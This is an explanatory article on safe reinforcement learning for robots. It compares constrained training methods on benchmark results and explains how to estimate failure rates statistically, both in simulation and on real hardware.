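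The table shows results from the hardest versions of navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, and from two tasks with a speed limit. Each percentage is the share of episodes without a violation. The number in brackets is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% (7.5) | 86% (7.5) | 81% (11) | 99% (0.96) |
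| Point Push | 79% (0.33) | 59% (−0.29) | 78% (−0.49) | 77% (−1.2) |
| Car Push | 71% (0.38) | 65% (−0.13) | 89% (−0.19) | 93% (−1.3) |
| Point Goal | 68% (1.6) | 47% (1.3) | 79% (0.09) | 86% (−1.3) |
| Car Goal | 66% (1.4) | 45% (1.2) | 75% (0.23) | 82% (−0.73) |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% (860) | 58% (510) | 60% (72) | 100% (880) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% (48) | 57% (18) | 33% (1.3) | 99% (−3.8) |

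On the Push and Goal tasks, no method came close to eliminating violations. CPO was the safest of the four on three of these tasks, but its rewards were negative on all of them. SB-TRPO had a positive reward on every task, but about a third of its episodes in the Goal tasks included a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when using such a policy.

They did not test a fixed penalty, but a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero is similar to one. Cost cannot be negative, so the average cost is never below the limit and λ never falls, even after the agent improves. It rises fastest early in training, when the agent fails most. A fixed penalty is at least a reasonable alternative when the limit is zero, since Nangue Tasse and colleagues' learned penalty led to far fewer failures than two constrained methods with that limit.

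### What a limit on average cost permits

A limit above zero permits some violations, and training for reward encourages the agent to commit them. Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for four existing methods. CPO's share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1% in Swimmer Velocity and from 99% to 54% in Car Circle.

They conclude that the higher limit reduced safety on the easier tasks without much improvement in reward. This holds for Swimmer Velocity, but CPO's reward in Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3, even with unsafe episodes counted as zero. The higher limit let CPO learn a task on which it had made little progress under the stricter one.

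An average also doesn't show how cost is distributed across episodes. SB-TRPO's average cost in Point Goal was 18, which would count as safe under a limit of 25. Only 32% of episodes had any cost, so those episodes averaged about 56.

Ray and colleagues mention other limits that can address this. One caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a given level, and another caps the average cost of the worst episodes. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, while another has no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 2,000 in the rest. Both average 20 overall, but over the worst 5% of episodes the first averages 20 and the second averages 400. A limit of 25 on that worst-case average would rule out only the second policy.

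Very small limits are hard to enforce because rare failures make the measured cost noisy. If a designer allows one collision per million trips and the program adjusts λ after every batch of 1,000 trips, λ falls after most batches and jumps after any batch with a collision, whether or not the policy meets the limit.

### Why the price overshoots

λ can also overshoot when failures are common. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest just as the cost reaches the limit. The agent then continues to become more cautious. In the earlier example, if the cost drops to 10, each update lowers λ by only 3 × (0.025 − 0.01) = 0.045. Five such updates are needed to undo the first increase of 0.225. By then, the agent may have gone back to taking too many risks.

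Tomilin and colleagues used a Lagrangian method to train a four-legged robot to walk within a speed limit in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. The cost oscillated around 25 in both suites, so whether such a policy counts as safe can depend on when training stops.

PPOPID reduces the overshoot by adding a term proportional to the current excess, so the term disappears as soon as the cost falls to the limit. During training on the easiest level, PPOPID exceeded the limit by less than PPOLag did on every task where either method exceeded it.

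Ray and colleagues also hoped that constraints would keep agents safe while they learn. The evidence so far is mixed. The Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym had about a quarter of ordinary PPO's cost over all of training. In CRAX, however, all four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked noticeably exceeded the cost limit on two navigation tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 units on average during training, although its final policy was safe.

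### Designing the cost function

A constraint only controls what the cost function measures. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem of writing a correct function from the reward to the cost.

The cost function also determines which events the agent can trade against each other. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to any step with one or more unsafe events, so touching a fragile vase used up as much of the allowance as hitting a moving object. A designer who considers one of these worse can give it a higher cost or its own limit.

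Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product, but they do not test this in their experiments.

### When the reward still decides the risk

The reward at failure still matters when a constraint is added. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) shows this with a robot that loses 1 point for each step it takes towards a goal. Some squares may disable the robot, which ends the episode and stops the loss of points. The constraint allows up to a 90% chance of failure.

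The table compares three routes that all satisfy the constraint. The failure probabilities follow from the returns that Van Havermaet and colleagues report.

| Route | Chance of failure | Return if failure gives 0 | Return if failure gives −10 | Return if failure gives −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 87.5% | −3 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Middle | 10% | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Safe | 0% | −8 | −8 | −8 |

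With a reward of 0 at failure, the robot does best on the risky route, because it stops losing points once it breaks down. With a reward of −100, it takes the long safe route. It chooses the middle route, which Van Havermaet and colleagues consider correct, only if the penalty is between about 1 and 42. This range is wide, but the designer has to know the three routes to calculate it.

Masked Constrained Policy Optimization leaves the rewards at unsafe endings out of training by ignoring the errors in predicted reward that result from those endings. The value function then estimates what the agent would earn if it survived, and the method enforces the survival threshold with a separate estimate of cost. Setting the rewards at unsafe endings to zero would not be enough, because the robot would then take the risky route.

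They compared this method with CPO in a task where the agent could take a shortcut across a dangerous lake. CPO mostly avoided the lake when the reward for failure was −500, and avoided it entirely when the reward was −5,000. The masked method performed the same with both rewards and found a shorter route. In a similar task with a reward of 0 for failure, CPO learned to seek out danger, while the masked method found a shorter and less risky route.

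These tests allowed failure probabilities of 80% and 90%, which Van Havermaet and colleagues chose because the methods differ most at those levels. The masked method also took more risk than CPO in the lake task. It is an improvement only if the designer does not care how many failures occur within the limit. If losing half the robots is worse than losing a tenth of them, the reward should still include a penalty for each loss.

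### A rule for choosing

If a designer knows what each unit of cost is worth, a fixed penalty is the better choice. For example, a robot should use more electricity whenever the extra work is worth more than the extra power. A limit would stop the robot at an arbitrary point.

A constraint is more suitable if the designer can only say how much cost is acceptable and that amount is above zero. If a few very bad episodes would matter more than many mild ones, the limit should apply to the worst episodes or to the share of episodes with a violation. Training with several limits shows how much reward the agent loses under each one. When Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPOLag, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

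If no failure is acceptable and some policy can avoid failure with certainty, the designer should start with a fixed penalty above the calculated threshold or a learned penalty. A Lagrangian method with a limit of zero has little advantage here. The trained policy may still fail, so the designer should measure the share of episodes without a failure and add a filter that corrects unsafe actions.

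If every policy has some chance of failing, the designer has to choose an acceptable risk of failure and set it as a limit. When that risk is too small to measure during training, neither a limit nor a penalty can reliably keep the agent within it, so the agent needs a separate safeguard.

Some tasks need both a fixed penalty and a limit. A warehouse robot might have a limit on how often it brushes against shelves and a penalty for falling over. If falls also count towards a limit, the designer should check whether the penalty still influences how much risk the robot takes, by retraining it with a fall penalty ten times larger. The penalty still has an influence if the old and new policies are both within the limit but take different amounts of risk.

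## Counting failures and relating them to real-world risk

Benchmarks report how often a policy fails, for instance as falls per hundred episodes or cost per episode. Someone who wants to run the policy on a real machine needs to know its risk, which also depends on how much harm each failure does:

risk per hour = failures per hour × average harm per failure

If a machine can fail in several ways, its risk is the sum of this product over all of them. For a car, risk is usually measured per mile instead of per hour. Any such figure holds only under particular conditions, such as level floors or dry roads.

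### Failures that do unequal harm

A failure count gives the same weight to a pole leaning at 13° in Cart Pole and a humanoid that falls and breaks its arm in a walking task. Harm can also vary widely within a task. Some suites grade cost by how far a robot enters a hazard zone, but where every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot that grazes the zone adds as much cost as one that hits a pillar at full speed.

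A robot that fails less often can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose that brushing against a shelf does $10 of damage and a fall does $5,000. In 1,000 hours, one warehouse robot fails 21 times, with 20 brushes and 1 fall, and does $5,200 of damage. Another fails 8 times, with 5 brushes and 3 falls, and does $15,050 of damage, almost three times as much.

A designer can recover part of this information from the simulator, which already calculates the speed of each impact. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at 2 metres per second has 16 times the energy of one at 0.5. Logging impact speeds lets the designer count hard and gentle collisions separately. The designer still needs information from outside the simulation to judge how serious a broken arm or an injured bystander would be.

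### Ten seconds at a time

Failure rates per episode can be compared between tasks only after converting them to a common unit of time, because episodes differ in length. A full Cart Pole episode lasts 500 steps, or 10 seconds, so a policy that fails in 1% of episodes fails 3.6 times an hour. The same 1% means 4.5 failures an hour for Hopper, whose 1,000-step episodes last 8 seconds, but only 0.7 for Ant, whose episodes last 50 seconds.

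The conversion assumes that failure is equally likely at every moment, which short episodes cannot confirm. Suppose a Cart Pole policy keeps the pole upright but lets the cart drift from the middle at 0.2 metres per second. At the end of a 10-second episode the cart is 2 metres from the middle, inside the 2.4-metre limit, so the policy passes every test, but it would fail every time about two seconds later. Each episode also starts with a fresh machine, whereas a real robot's motors heat up and its battery runs down.

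Tests on hardware can be short too. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) presents a framework for training humanoids to cross rough ground. In what it calls a long-duration test, the robot walked over stairs and flat surfaces for 4 minutes without falling.

### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose a policy has a probability p of failing in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance that it gets through n episodes without a failure is

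(1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy has a probability p of failing in each episode, independently of the others, the chance that it completes a test of n episodes without failing is (1 − p)^n. For large n, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians use 3 ÷ n as the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after a test without failures.

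Tomilin and colleagues test each finished CRAX policy on 128 episodes. If a policy never fails in those episodes, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 128, or about 2.3% per episode. For 10-second episodes, that limit is about 8 failures an hour. The same rule applies to continuous running, so the humanoid's 4 minutes without a fall are compatible with up to 45 falls an hour.

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million episodes without a failure. A policy needs a failure rate well below that target to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true rate of exactly one in a million passes 5% of the time, and one with a rate of one in ten million passes 74% of the time.

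A test of this size is practical in a fast simulator. CRAX can simulate about a million steps per second on a single graphics processor in its faster tasks, so 3 million episodes of 500 steps take 25 minutes. On hardware, 3 million ten-second episodes take 347 days of continuous running. At one failure per million of these episodes, a machine that runs day and night would fail about every four months.

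Small tests also make it hard to tell two policies apart. If one policy fails in 1% of episodes and another in 2%, running 128 episodes of each will typically produce one or two failures for the better policy and two or three for the worse. In about a third of these comparisons, the worse policy will fail no more often than the better one. Detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 2,300 episodes per policy.

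### Falls during training and falls afterwards

A published failure count may cover all of training or only the finished policy. Daneshmand and colleagues report both for their recovery-controller method, SafeExplorer. During 8 million training steps on Ant, an agent using ordinary PPO fell about 37,600 times, or once every 213 steps, while one using SafeExplorer fell 866 times, or once every 9,200 steps.

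These counts matter to anyone who plans to train on a physical robot, where each fall can break something, but they are a poor guide to how often the finished policy will fall. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the recovery controller and tested the trained agents, PPO's agents fell 939 times on average and SafeExplorer's fell 90 times. The ratio shrank from 43 to about 10. Neither figure applies to the system they recommend, which keeps the recovery controller on.

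The total number of falls in training also depends on how quickly an agent falls. When training lasts a fixed number of steps, an agent that falls after 50 steps in every episode starts ten times as many episodes as one that falls after 500, so it falls ten times as often. Both have a failure rate of 100% per episode.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

Average cost also hides how long each violation lasts. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that one long stay in a hazard zone is usually more harmful than several short ones with the same total cost, and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary lies.

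They therefore measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a share of the episode's length. They keep the highest value from each batch of episodes the agent collects between updates, then average the worst tenth of these values within each third of training.

One test task rewards an agent for getting close to the centre of a circle that it must not enter. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. The table shows averages over three training runs on the hardest level. WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of all episodes.

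| Method | Cost per step over all of training | Longest run, first third | Longest run, middle third | Longest run, last third | Finished policy's cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per step, but late in training WCSAC's worst episodes included about 25 unsafe steps in a row, compared with 10 for CPO. The real gap is probably wider, because each CPO batch had ten episodes and each WCSAC batch had only one, and taking the highest count from ten episodes instead of one can only raise CPO's figure.

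The finished policies rank in the opposite order. WCSAC's policies almost never entered the circle, while CPO's exceeded the cost limit. The new measure describes how dangerous the training was, which may not matter to a designer who trains in simulation.

A low score can also come from an unsafe policy. TRPO-Lagrangian had the shortest runs late in training because its agent took the quickest route, straight through the forbidden circle, in about 9 steps each time. Eckel and colleagues point out that this is visible in the cost curve, which stays above the limit.

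Eckel and colleagues also tested the speed-limit task for Hopper, where a fall ends the episode and stops the cost from rising. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a method that penalises the agent more steeply as it nears the cost limit, but its episodes were also much shorter. When they divided the cost by episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB.

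Dividing the number of speeding steps by episode length can also mislead. A Hopper that speeds for 4 steps and ends the episode by falling on the fifth scores 0.8, while one that speeds for 500 consecutive steps out of 1,000 scores 0.5. The score doesn't measure damage from falls.

### Searching for rare failures

A random test draws its start states as the benchmark does, so most of its episodes begin in easy situations and it can miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using about 300,000 episodes for each. The median agent then fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have shown no falls 91% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would have required more episodes than training did.

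Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the start state, whether the agent would fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which fell often. To look for a failure, the program draws many possible start states, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

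In the median case, this search found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000, which cut the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes. For a simulated racing car, it found a collision after 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

Testers who start episodes only from dangerous states will overestimate how often an agent fails, unless they correct for that choice. Suppose that 1% of episodes normally start in a dangerous state, and that the agent fails in one in 1,000 of these and never in the rest. Its true failure rate is then one in 100,000. A tester who starts only from dangerous states will see about one failure in 1,000 episodes, and can recover the true rate by multiplying the measured rate by 1%, a correction called *importance sampling*.

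Uesato and colleagues prove that the most efficient test draws each start state in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. A start state with a 1% chance of failure is then drawn ten times as often as an equally common one with a 0.01% chance. With their learned predictor, they needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

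The targeted search also helped in choosing between 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. Random testing produced no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the targeted search was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average.

This method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training has removed the old faults and introduced a new one, the predictor may steer the tests away from the new fault, and the estimate will usually be too low. The search also covers only start states that the benchmark can produce.

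Recent work applies the same idea to more realistic robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate of a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, at about 3.6 in 10,000 runs. They trained a risk predictor on the outcomes of earlier runs and used it to choose difficult terrain for further training, after which the failure rate fell to about 1.5 in 10,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with an adaptive search to reach critical regions that ordinary sampling would rarely visit.

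On hardware, the number of trials remains a problem. He et al. tested a robot arm in 50 weighted trials and estimated that their method reduced its failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%. When a few trials carry most of the weight, the others hardly affect the result. By the usual formula, these 50 trials provided as much information as about 12 ordinary ones. One failure in 12 trials is a rate of about 8%, which is larger than the estimated improvement of 7.5 percentage points.

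### The same policy under other conditions

A failure rate is an average over the situations in which the tester runs the policy. Suppose a robot falls on 1% of its walks across a flat floor and on 20% of its walks up a staircase. If 5% of the walks in a benchmark are up staircases, the robot's failure rate is about 2%. In a building where 40% of its walks are up staircases, the same robot falls on 8.6% of all its walks.

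*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Bianco, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of this kind in simulated drones that fly through a narrow gap. A drone that used its camera got through 98.9% of the stationary gaps it had trained on, but its success rate dropped to 6.6% when the gap swung like a pendulum.

Another drone controller, trained to fly through swinging gaps, succeeded in 99.3% of 1,000 simulated flights. Bianco and colleagues then tested it in a more accurate simulator, where it succeeded in 81 of 100 flights, and on a real drone, where it succeeded in 8 of 10. The failure rate rose from 0.7% to about 20% in both tests. With only ten real flights, the true failure rate on the real drone could plausibly be between 6% and 51%, but even 6% is more than eight times the rate in the training simulator. In both real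 failures, the drone flew too low and hit the bottom edge of the gap.

Simulators can also overstate failure. In *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes for testing robot arms, one policy for stacking dishes succeeded in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones. Because the error can go in either direction, no single correction factor can convert simulated failure rates into real ones.

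Rankings transferred better. *SimFoundry* compared three policies on two of its tasks, and *DREAM* did so on both of its tasks. On these four tasks, the simulator never ranked a policy above one that did better in reality. A random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six, so a single task is weak evidence, but chance is a less likely explanation for all four results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of agents that write code for robots, cites a simulator whose scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with their real-world scores.

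Good results for robot arms may not carry over to walking robots. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) worked with the Unitree G1 humanoid. Late in training, its simulated reward levels off and fluctuates, leaving thousands of policies that score about the same. Khor and Weng argue that simulated scores do not reliably predict which of these will work best on the robot, and that designers usually find out by trial and error. They propose ranking policies by their worst expected score over all situations within a set distance of the simulated ones.

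Falls are especially hard to reproduce in simulation. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a simulator until its sensor readings match those from a real robot. The Digit humanoid fell when it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking, and the method found no settings that made the simulated robot fall in the same way. The method needs recordings of behaviour that mostly works.

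Simulators that learn from data have a related weakness. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied neural networks that predict the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and can replace a physics simulator in training. The available recording covers 200 seconds of walking without a fall, so a network trained on it has no example of a fall to learn from. However, a policy running in such a simulator falls only when the network predicts a fall.

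Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch on this recording produced policies that fell or stood still in a separate physics model. Singh also adjusted 18 copies of the original researchers' network using new data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced policies that failed. Singh used no real robot, so these results show only that a policy can fail when it moves from one simulator to another.

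Some policies transfer well from simulation to reality. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone that had to get off the ground and return to a stable hover performed about as well in reality as in simulation. The paper attributes this partly to a low-level controller that compensates for differences between the simulated and real drones.

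A few real trials can show how far to trust a particular simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that runs the same trials in simulation and on hardware, then uses many more simulated trials to make the estimate of real performance more precise. The benefit depends on how well the paired results agree, and when they agreed poorly, the estimate was no more precise than one from the real trials alone.

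### Crashes per mile

Road safety researchers measure exposure, severity and conditions directly. They count crashes per million miles, separate minor crashes from those that injure or kill, and compare drivers on similar roads.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that US law requires. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles that led to a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the results apply to the places where its cars drove.

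The number of miles such a comparison needs depends on the severity of the crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer for deaths was

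3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles would be enough for them. Waymo's 56.7 million miles could therefore support firm conclusions about injuries but not about deaths.

The same calculation turns 128 episodes without a failure into a limit of 2.3%. The road figures are more informative because a mile on a public road already includes the traffic, weather and mistakes by other drivers that a benchmark's designer would have to anticipate.

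### What benchmark counts can establish

Benchmarks are useful for comparing methods because their conditions are fixed. Every policy is tested with the same physics and the same kinds of hazard, so a difference in failure counts comes from the policies or from chance. Running more trials can reduce the part due to chance.

Those trials have to include new training runs as well as new test episodes, because two runs of the same method can produce very different policies. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on eight tasks to see how many runs a reliable comparison needs. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval for a method's final score was about ±90% of the average score. With three runs it was ±40%, and with five ±22%. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the result looked more certain than it did after 20 runs.

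Fixed conditions also let a designer check whether changing a policy has introduced new failures. He and colleagues ran an original and a retrained system for controlling two robot arms on the same 1,000 simulated episodes. Total failures fell from 144 to 133. The retrained system succeeded in 19 episodes where the original had failed, and failed in 8 where the original had succeeded. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty, so the evidence for an overall improvement is modest. The 8 new failures are still worth examining, since a designer can replay each from the same start state to see what went wrong.
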